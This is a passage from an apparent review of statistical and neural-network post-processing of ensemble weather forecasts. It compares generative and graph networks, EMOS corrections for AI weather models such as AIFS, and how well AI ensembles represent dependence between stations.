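Ignoring the correlation costs the manager 22 per cent of the earnings, while by Pinson and Tastu's calculation it would worsen the energy score by less than 15 per cent. Getting the correlation slightly wrong costs only about 0.1 per cent of the earnings. Nearly all of the value in this example therefore comes from having roughly the right dependence. If the penalty were only twice the price, the best promise would be the median, 100 MWh, whatever the correlation, so knowing the dependence would not increase the earnings.

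How much a better score benefits users therefore depends on the decision. In Feldmann and colleagues' test, modelling the correlation improved the energy score by 1 per cent but forecasts of motorway frost by 23 per cent. Users who care about a total, a minimum or a sequence of hours can compute that quantity from each ensemble member and score it with the CRPS or the Brier score. Neither the COBASE test nor Lakatos's did this, so they do not show whether a gain of 1 or 2 per cent in the energy score would change anyone's decision.

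## Neural networks and AI weather models, 2018–2026

A dependence template takes its rank order from past weather or the raw ensemble, and it has no obvious place for other information. Cloud cover, humidity and the season may all affect how closely the errors at two stations are related, but the two-step methods mostly ignore them. Rasp and Lerch showed in 2018 that such predictors greatly improve one-variable forecasts. Researchers have since built networks that correct all margins at once and can use the same predictors for the dependence. Other networks have begun to produce forecasts in place of the weather model, which raises the question of whether those forecasts need EMOS at all.

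### From random noise to joint forecasts

Chen, Janke and colleagues (2024), in *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, built a generative network, which outputs random samples from a distribution instead of the distribution's parameters. To forecast the temperature at a group of stations, it works in five steps:

1. Take the ensemble mean and standard deviation of every available weather variable at each station.
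2. Correct the mean temperature at each station with a linear formula, as in a MOS regression.
3. Draw ten independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and multiply them by ten scale factors, which one part of the network computes from the ensemble standard deviations.
4. Feed the scaled numbers into another part of the network, together with the ensemble statistics, the stations' positions and altitudes, and the day of the year. The output is one deviation per station.
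5. Add the deviations to the corrected means. The result is one member of the joint forecast.

Repeating steps 3 to 5 with new random numbers gives another member, so the ensemble can be any size. For wind speed, applying log(1 + eˣ) at the end keeps the values positive.

The deviations at different stations are linked because they share the same ten random numbers. Suppose only two of these numbers matter, and the deviations are 1.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ at one station and 1.5z₁ − 0.5z₂ at another. Each deviation has a variance of 2.5, their covariance is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2, and their correlation is 0.8. The multipliers depend on the predictors, so the correlation can differ between a windy day and a foggy one.

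The network is trained with the energy score, which needs only samples, because it does not provide the formula for the forecast density that maximum likelihood requires. For each day in the training data, the network produces 50 vectors, and the program computes their energy score against the observed vector. Gradient descent then changes the network's weights to lower the average score. Chen and colleagues trained the network ten times from different random starting weights and drew five members from each version.

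### The test on German stations

Chen and colleagues used 48-hour forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble for 419 German temperature stations and 198 wind stations. They trained on 2007 to 2014, tuned the settings on 2015 and tested on 2016. They picked a station at random, added its nearest neighbours to make a group of 5, 10 or 20, and fitted every method to that group, repeating this 100 times. The reference was local EMOS with ensemble copula coupling (ECC). They also combined the one-variable network of Rasp and Lerch with ECC and with a Gaussian copula.

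| | Stations | EMOS with ECC | One-variable network with ECC | One-variable network with Gaussian copula | Generative network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, energy score | 5 | 2.27 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| | 10 | 3.37 | 2.91 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| | 20 | 4.87 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 4.26 |
| Temperature, variogram score | 5 | 4.81 | 4.12 | 3.74 | 3.50 |
| | 10 | 22.6 | 19.5 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| | 20 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 80.7 | 77.8 |
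| Wind speed, energy score | 5 | 1.69 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.44 |
| | 10 | 2.55 | 2.31 | 2.30 | 2.16 |
| | 20 | 3.52 | 3.23 | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Wind speed, variogram score | 5 | 4.37 | 4.01 | 3.66 | 3.31 |
| | 10 | 20.2 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
| | 20 | 82.5 | 75.6 | 72.3 | 67.0 |

Compared with EMOS and ECC, the generative network lowered the energy score by 13 to 15 per cent and the variogram score by 19 to 27 per cent. Much of this improvement comes from the extra predictors, since the one-variable network with a Gaussian copula, which used the same predictors for its margins, achieved a large part of it.

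For wind speed, the generative network was still 6 to 7 per cent better than that combination on the energy score. Its CRPS at single stations was also 7 per cent better, at 0.54 against 0.58, so better forecasts at single stations could explain the whole gain in the energy score. For temperature, its energy score was no better, and its CRPS was 4 per cent worse, at 0.79 against 0.76. But its variogram score was 4 to 6 per cent better, which suggests that it represented the dependence between stations better than the copula did.

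In Diebold–Mariano tests on 100 groups of ten stations, the generative network had a significantly better variogram score for temperature than the one-variable network with a copula in 84 groups. Its energy score was significantly better in only 7 groups and significantly worse in 2.

The generative network also lost most of its advantage over the one-variable networks when Chen and colleagues gave it only the ensemble forecasts of the target variable. It still beat EMOS combined with either ECC or the copula, which used the same inputs, so joint training helps somewhat on its own. The larger gains require both joint training and extra predictors.

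ECC did worse than the Gaussian copula on the variogram score whichever margins it used. The ensemble data had a grid spacing of half a degree, about 55 km from north to south, so neighbouring stations get nearly the same raw value in each member, and ECC probably makes their errors too similar. Feldmann and colleagues had found the same problem in temperature differences over short distances.

### Training a graph network on two scores

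Lakatos (2025), in *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing*, used a different kind of network and changed what it minimises. In a graph neural network, each station is a node, and a line joins any two stations closer than a chosen distance. Each layer combines a station's own numbers **x**_d with the average of its neighbours' numbers:

**h**_d = W₁**x**_d + W₂ · (average of **x** over the neighbours of d)

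All stations share the matrices W₁ and W₂. The last layer outputs a full set of corrected members for each station, 8 in one test and 51 in the other. This network uses no random noise, so the number of members is fixed before training.

The training loss combines the energy score (ES) and the variogram score (VS):

Loss = w · ES + (1 − w) · c · VS

The constant c is the ratio of the two average scores for the raw ensemble, which keeps the much larger variogram score from dominating the loss. The loss needs both scores because the energy score is only weakly sensitive to wrong correlations and the variogram score is unaffected by a shared bias. In Lakatos's trials, too much weight on the energy score reduced the gains in the variogram score, while too much on the variogram score worsened both the energy score and the CRPS. The best w was 0.9 in one test and 0.3 in the other.

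The first test covered solar irradiance at 18 stations in northern Chile in 2021, with hourly forecasts up to 48 hours ahead from an eight-member regional ensemble. The second covered visibility at 30 stations in Germany, the Czech Republic and Poland in 2020 and 2021, with forecasts up to five days ahead from ECMWF's 51-member ensemble. For irradiance, the one-variable method was EMOS with a censored normal distribution. For visibility, which stations report in 84 steps, it was logistic regression for ordered categories. The table compares variogram scores with those of the same graph network trained on the energy score alone. The irradiance figures cover only the hours with enough sunlight to matter for solar power.

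| Variogram score | Irradiance | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| One-variable method, not reordered | 66% worse | 26% worse |
| One-variable method with ECC | 43% worse | 1% better |
| One-variable method with Schaake shuffle | 34% worse | 3% better |
| Graph network trained on CRPS | 2% worse | 27% worse |
| Graph network trained on both scores | 5% better | 5% better |

Adding the variogram score to the loss also improved the energy score by 4 per cent for irradiance and 0.4 per cent for visibility, and slightly improved the CRPS in both tests.

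EMOS did badly on irradiance largely because of its marginal distributions, since its CRPS was 20 per cent higher than that of the graph network trained on both scores. A simple one-variable network that outputs members directly, reordered by the Schaake shuffle, matched the energy-trained graph network almost exactly. Joint training therefore improved the variogram score over a good two-step method by about 5 per cent for irradiance and about 2 per cent for visibility.

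As in the earlier comparisons of two-step methods, the forecasts without reordering consisted of evenly spaced quantiles, so they were probably perfectly dependent rather than independent. For visibility, the graph network trained on the CRPS scored almost the same as these sorted quantiles, probably because each of its 51 outputs settled at a fixed quantile level. All stations share the same weights, so output 1 would then be the lowest value at every station. The CRPS does not penalise this because it does not depend on how members at different stations are paired.

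Lakatos chose the weight w by counting how often the network significantly beat calibrated reference forecasts. If she counted on the same days she used for the final scores, the reported gains are somewhat too large.

### Other joint models

The five-variable network of Yi and Seo gives the clearest evidence that the dependence a network learns between variables changes with the weather. When they kept its marginal distributions but replaced its correlations with one fixed matrix per lead time, estimated from the training data, the logarithmic score worsened by 0.4 to 1.5 per forecast, and the CRPS of the difference between station and sea level pressure worsened by 11 to 25 per cent. Giving each station the correlation matrix predicted for another station at the same time worsened that CRPS by 7 to 15 per cent.

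Yi and Seo's network still needed a simple correction. For five variables, the squared distance between forecast and observation, scaled by the predicted covariance, should average 5. It averaged 4.2 at one hour ahead, where the forecasts were too wide, and 6.3 at twelve hours, where they were too narrow. They multiplied the covariance matrix by a single factor at each lead time, which leaves the correlations unchanged. At twelve hours this roughly halved the discrepancy.

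Other generative models produce forecasts for many stations at once. *STIPP* (2026) covers stations in the French Alps, and *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) uses a network that turns random noise into realistic forecasts in small steps. Both compute the variogram score only over small neighbourhoods of stations. In a large group, most pairs of stations are too far apart for their errors to be related, and with equal weights these pairs would dominate the score.

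### Data, tuning, upgrades and new stations

Neural networks take little computing time to train. Chen and colleagues trained ten networks for 20 stations in about two minutes on one graphics processor. Training data is a bigger constraint. Chen and colleagues used eight years of data, whereas EMOS has four coefficients and can work with 40 to 60 days. The graph network needed only 30 days for irradiance, where one network covered all stations and lead times. For visibility it needed 530 days, which left at most about 200 for testing, and Lakatos thinks that more data would have helped.

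Networks also have more settings to choose, including the number of layers and noise variables, the learning rate and, for graph networks, the distance within which locations count as neighbours. Results vary between training runs, so Chen and colleagues combined ten. Fifty runs would have taken five times as much computation and typically improved the energy score by less than 1 per cent.

Chen and colleagues used eight years of forecasts from several versions of a weather model because earlier studies suggested that the benefit of a long archive often outweighs the harm from changes in the model. Their results for 2016 support this, although no experiment isolated the effect of an upgrade. The problem is worse for AI weather models because they have short records. ECMWF's AI ensemble became operational in July 2025, and ECMWF replaced its first version in May 2026. A weather service could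 rerun the new version for past years with little computation, but an AI model has usually been trained on those same years. Its forecasts for them would therefore be more accurate than its forecasts for the future, and a correction fitted to them would be too weak. A moving window of recent forecasts avoids this, though after an upgrade it contains forecasts from both versions until the old ones drop out.

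The weights in the generative network of Chen and colleagues are specific to one fixed group of stations, so adding a station means training the network again with a past record for that station. A graph network shares its weights between stations, so it can produce forecasts for a place without observations. In preliminary trials by Lakatos, this approach improved forecasts by up to 20 per cent at some such stations, but it needs further work for places with a very different climate from the rest.

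### Do AI weather forecasts still need EMOS?

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on decades of gridded weather data to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. ECMWF runs one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Kocsis and Baran (2026) report in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* that AIFS runs ten times faster than IFS and uses about a thousandth of the energy. But AIFS has a coarser grid, with a spacing of about 30 km compared with 9 km for IFS.

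Kocsis and Baran compared the two 50-member ensembles' wind speed forecasts for 1 to 15 days ahead at 9,246 stations around the world. They fitted a truncated normal EMOS separately for each station and lead time, using the previous 60 days of data, and tested it from 13 September to 30 November 2025. Both raw ensembles were too narrow and had a worse CRPS than a forecast made from the last 50 observations at the station. After EMOS, both were significantly better than that forecast up to day 11.

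The raw AIFS ensemble had a CRPS about 4 per cent worse than that of IFS at every lead time. EMOS removed most of this difference. IFS kept a small, significant advantage up to day 4 and on day 15, while AIFS was slightly but not significantly ahead from day 5 to day 12. The corrected forecasts from the two systems also covered the observations equally well. Much of the raw difference therefore came from errors that a station-by-station regression can remove, such as those caused by AIFS's coarser grid.

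The test covered one variable and less than one season. With so little data, EMOS was somewhat fragile. A 30-day training window gave unstable coefficients for forecasts beyond day 10. Extreme winds in the training data sometimes led to a large negative location and a very wide distribution, so Kocsis and Baran added a penalty on large coefficients. They also tried quantile regression, which estimates each quantile separately without assuming a distribution. EMOS had the better CRPS up to day 7, but quantile regression gave flatter rank histograms and, after the first week, better forecasts of strong winds.

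Australia's Bureau of Meteorology obtained a similar result with a different correction. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, ran single AIFS forecasts through the Bureau's version of the IMPROVER system without changing any settings. The system uses the last 30 days of data to remove the bias at each grid point and then adjust the probabilities. At 569 stations between April and July 2024, it improved the AIFS forecasts of temperature, dew point and wind speed about as much as it improved ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Adding AIFS to a blend of the two physics-based forecasts improved the blend significantly, even where AIFS was not the best member.

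*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) likewise applies EMOS at each site to AIFS and the UK Met Office's global ensemble, then combines them. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* uses EMOS as a baseline correction for three more or less AI-based ensembles.

Correcting both kinds of model is also a fairer way to compare them. AI models are often trained to minimise the same squared error used to rank them, while weather services normally correct physics-based forecasts before publishing them. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) therefore used the same method, isotonic regression, to turn each model's single forecasts into probability distributions. It finds the distributions with the lowest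 CRPS on the test data, on condition that a higher model value never gives a lower distribution. They call the average CRPS of these distributions the potential CRPS.

One comparison used the potential CRPS to evaluate global forecasts for 2020 of pressure, temperature and wind speed, one to ten days ahead. Google DeepMind's GraphCast had a lower potential CRPS than ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model for every variable and lead time. Huawei's Pangu-Weather generally beat the ECMWF model for pressure and wind but not for temperature. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) extends the measure to extreme weather.

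This ranking differs from that of Kocsis and Baran, but the two studies measured different things. GraphCast did better in single forecasts, averaged over a 1.5-degree grid and checked against ECMWF's analysis, while the IFS did better in ensembles, at stations and with a finer grid. AI forecasts checked against stations still need correction about as much as physics-based ones do, and in the wind speed test they gained more from it.

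### Dependence in AI ensembles

Gneiting and colleagues point out that the potential CRPS is computed for one margin at a time, so it does not measure whether AI forecasts represent dependence across places and variables correctly. This matters when using an AI ensemble as the template for ECC.

AIFS was trained to minimise a version of the CRPS, which scores each grid point separately. Bonte and Vannitsem (2026), in *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, checked whether the AIFS members still have realistic spatial patterns. They used 100 forecasts, from July to November 2025, of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which describes the large-scale flow about 5.5 km up. For each forecast, they mapped the error of the ensemble mean and measured how much of that map they could rebuild by adding and subtracting the members' departures from the mean.

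At longer lead times, the rebuilt part of the error was about 0.7 times as long as the whole error for both AIFS and IFS, so it accounted for about half of the squared error. For artificial ensembles with the same amount of variation at each spatial scale, but in random places, the ratio was about 0.45. The spread of both systems therefore contains information about where errors will occur, although in the first hours both were barely better than the artificial ensembles.

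The two ensembles captured partly different error patterns, and Bonte and Vannitsem suggest combining them into one ensemble of 100 members. AIFS starts from the physics-based system's initial perturbations, which may account for some of its realistic structure. The test covered only a smooth field high above the ground.

A second global model, FGN, also trains on the CRPS of single margins, with a short vector of random numbers that affects the whole map. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) tests the dependence between places in FGN's forecasts by computing the CRPS of averages and maxima over areas, which depend on the correlations between places. A version of FGN with a network the same size as that of GenCast, Google DeepMind's earlier AI ensemble, matched or beat GenCast. This compares two AI models, so it does not show how close either is to the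 real atmosphere.

Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, found evidence on the other side. They trained a diffusion model, which gradually turns noise into a forecast, to predict weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. At lead times of 2 to 12 weeks, the model had a better CRPS than random draws from past years but a worse variogram score. The largest deficit was for the pair Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98.

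Howard and Barnes then compared models on a simplified atmosphere with known equations. With the true equations, the improvement in the variogram score was 0.91 times the improvement in the CRPS. This ratio was 0.75 for the diffusion model and between 0.42 and 0.58 for a network that gives a single forecast for each starting point. Training on the equivalent of up to 170 years of data did not close the gap between the two scores.

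A smaller improvement in the variogram score does not prove that the dependence is wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated normal forecast, with the right correlations, explains 20 per cent of the variance at each station and of the difference between stations. Its CRPS is 11 per cent better than that of the long-run distribution, but its variogram score with p = 0.5 is only about 3 per cent better. Some of the gap in the simplified atmosphere could therefore come from less accurate forecasts. The sea level result is harder to explain this way, because a calibrated joint forecast should not on average score worse than past observations. However, that result comes from a small model trained on 26 years of ocean data, not a global weather ensemble.

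None of these studies reorders corrected station forecasts by the ranks of an AI ensemble, which would be the direct test. One reason for caution is that if two stations share their nearest AIFS grid point, every member gives them the same raw value. ECC would then give their corrected forecasts identical rank orders, even though the forecast can be too high at one station and too low at the other.
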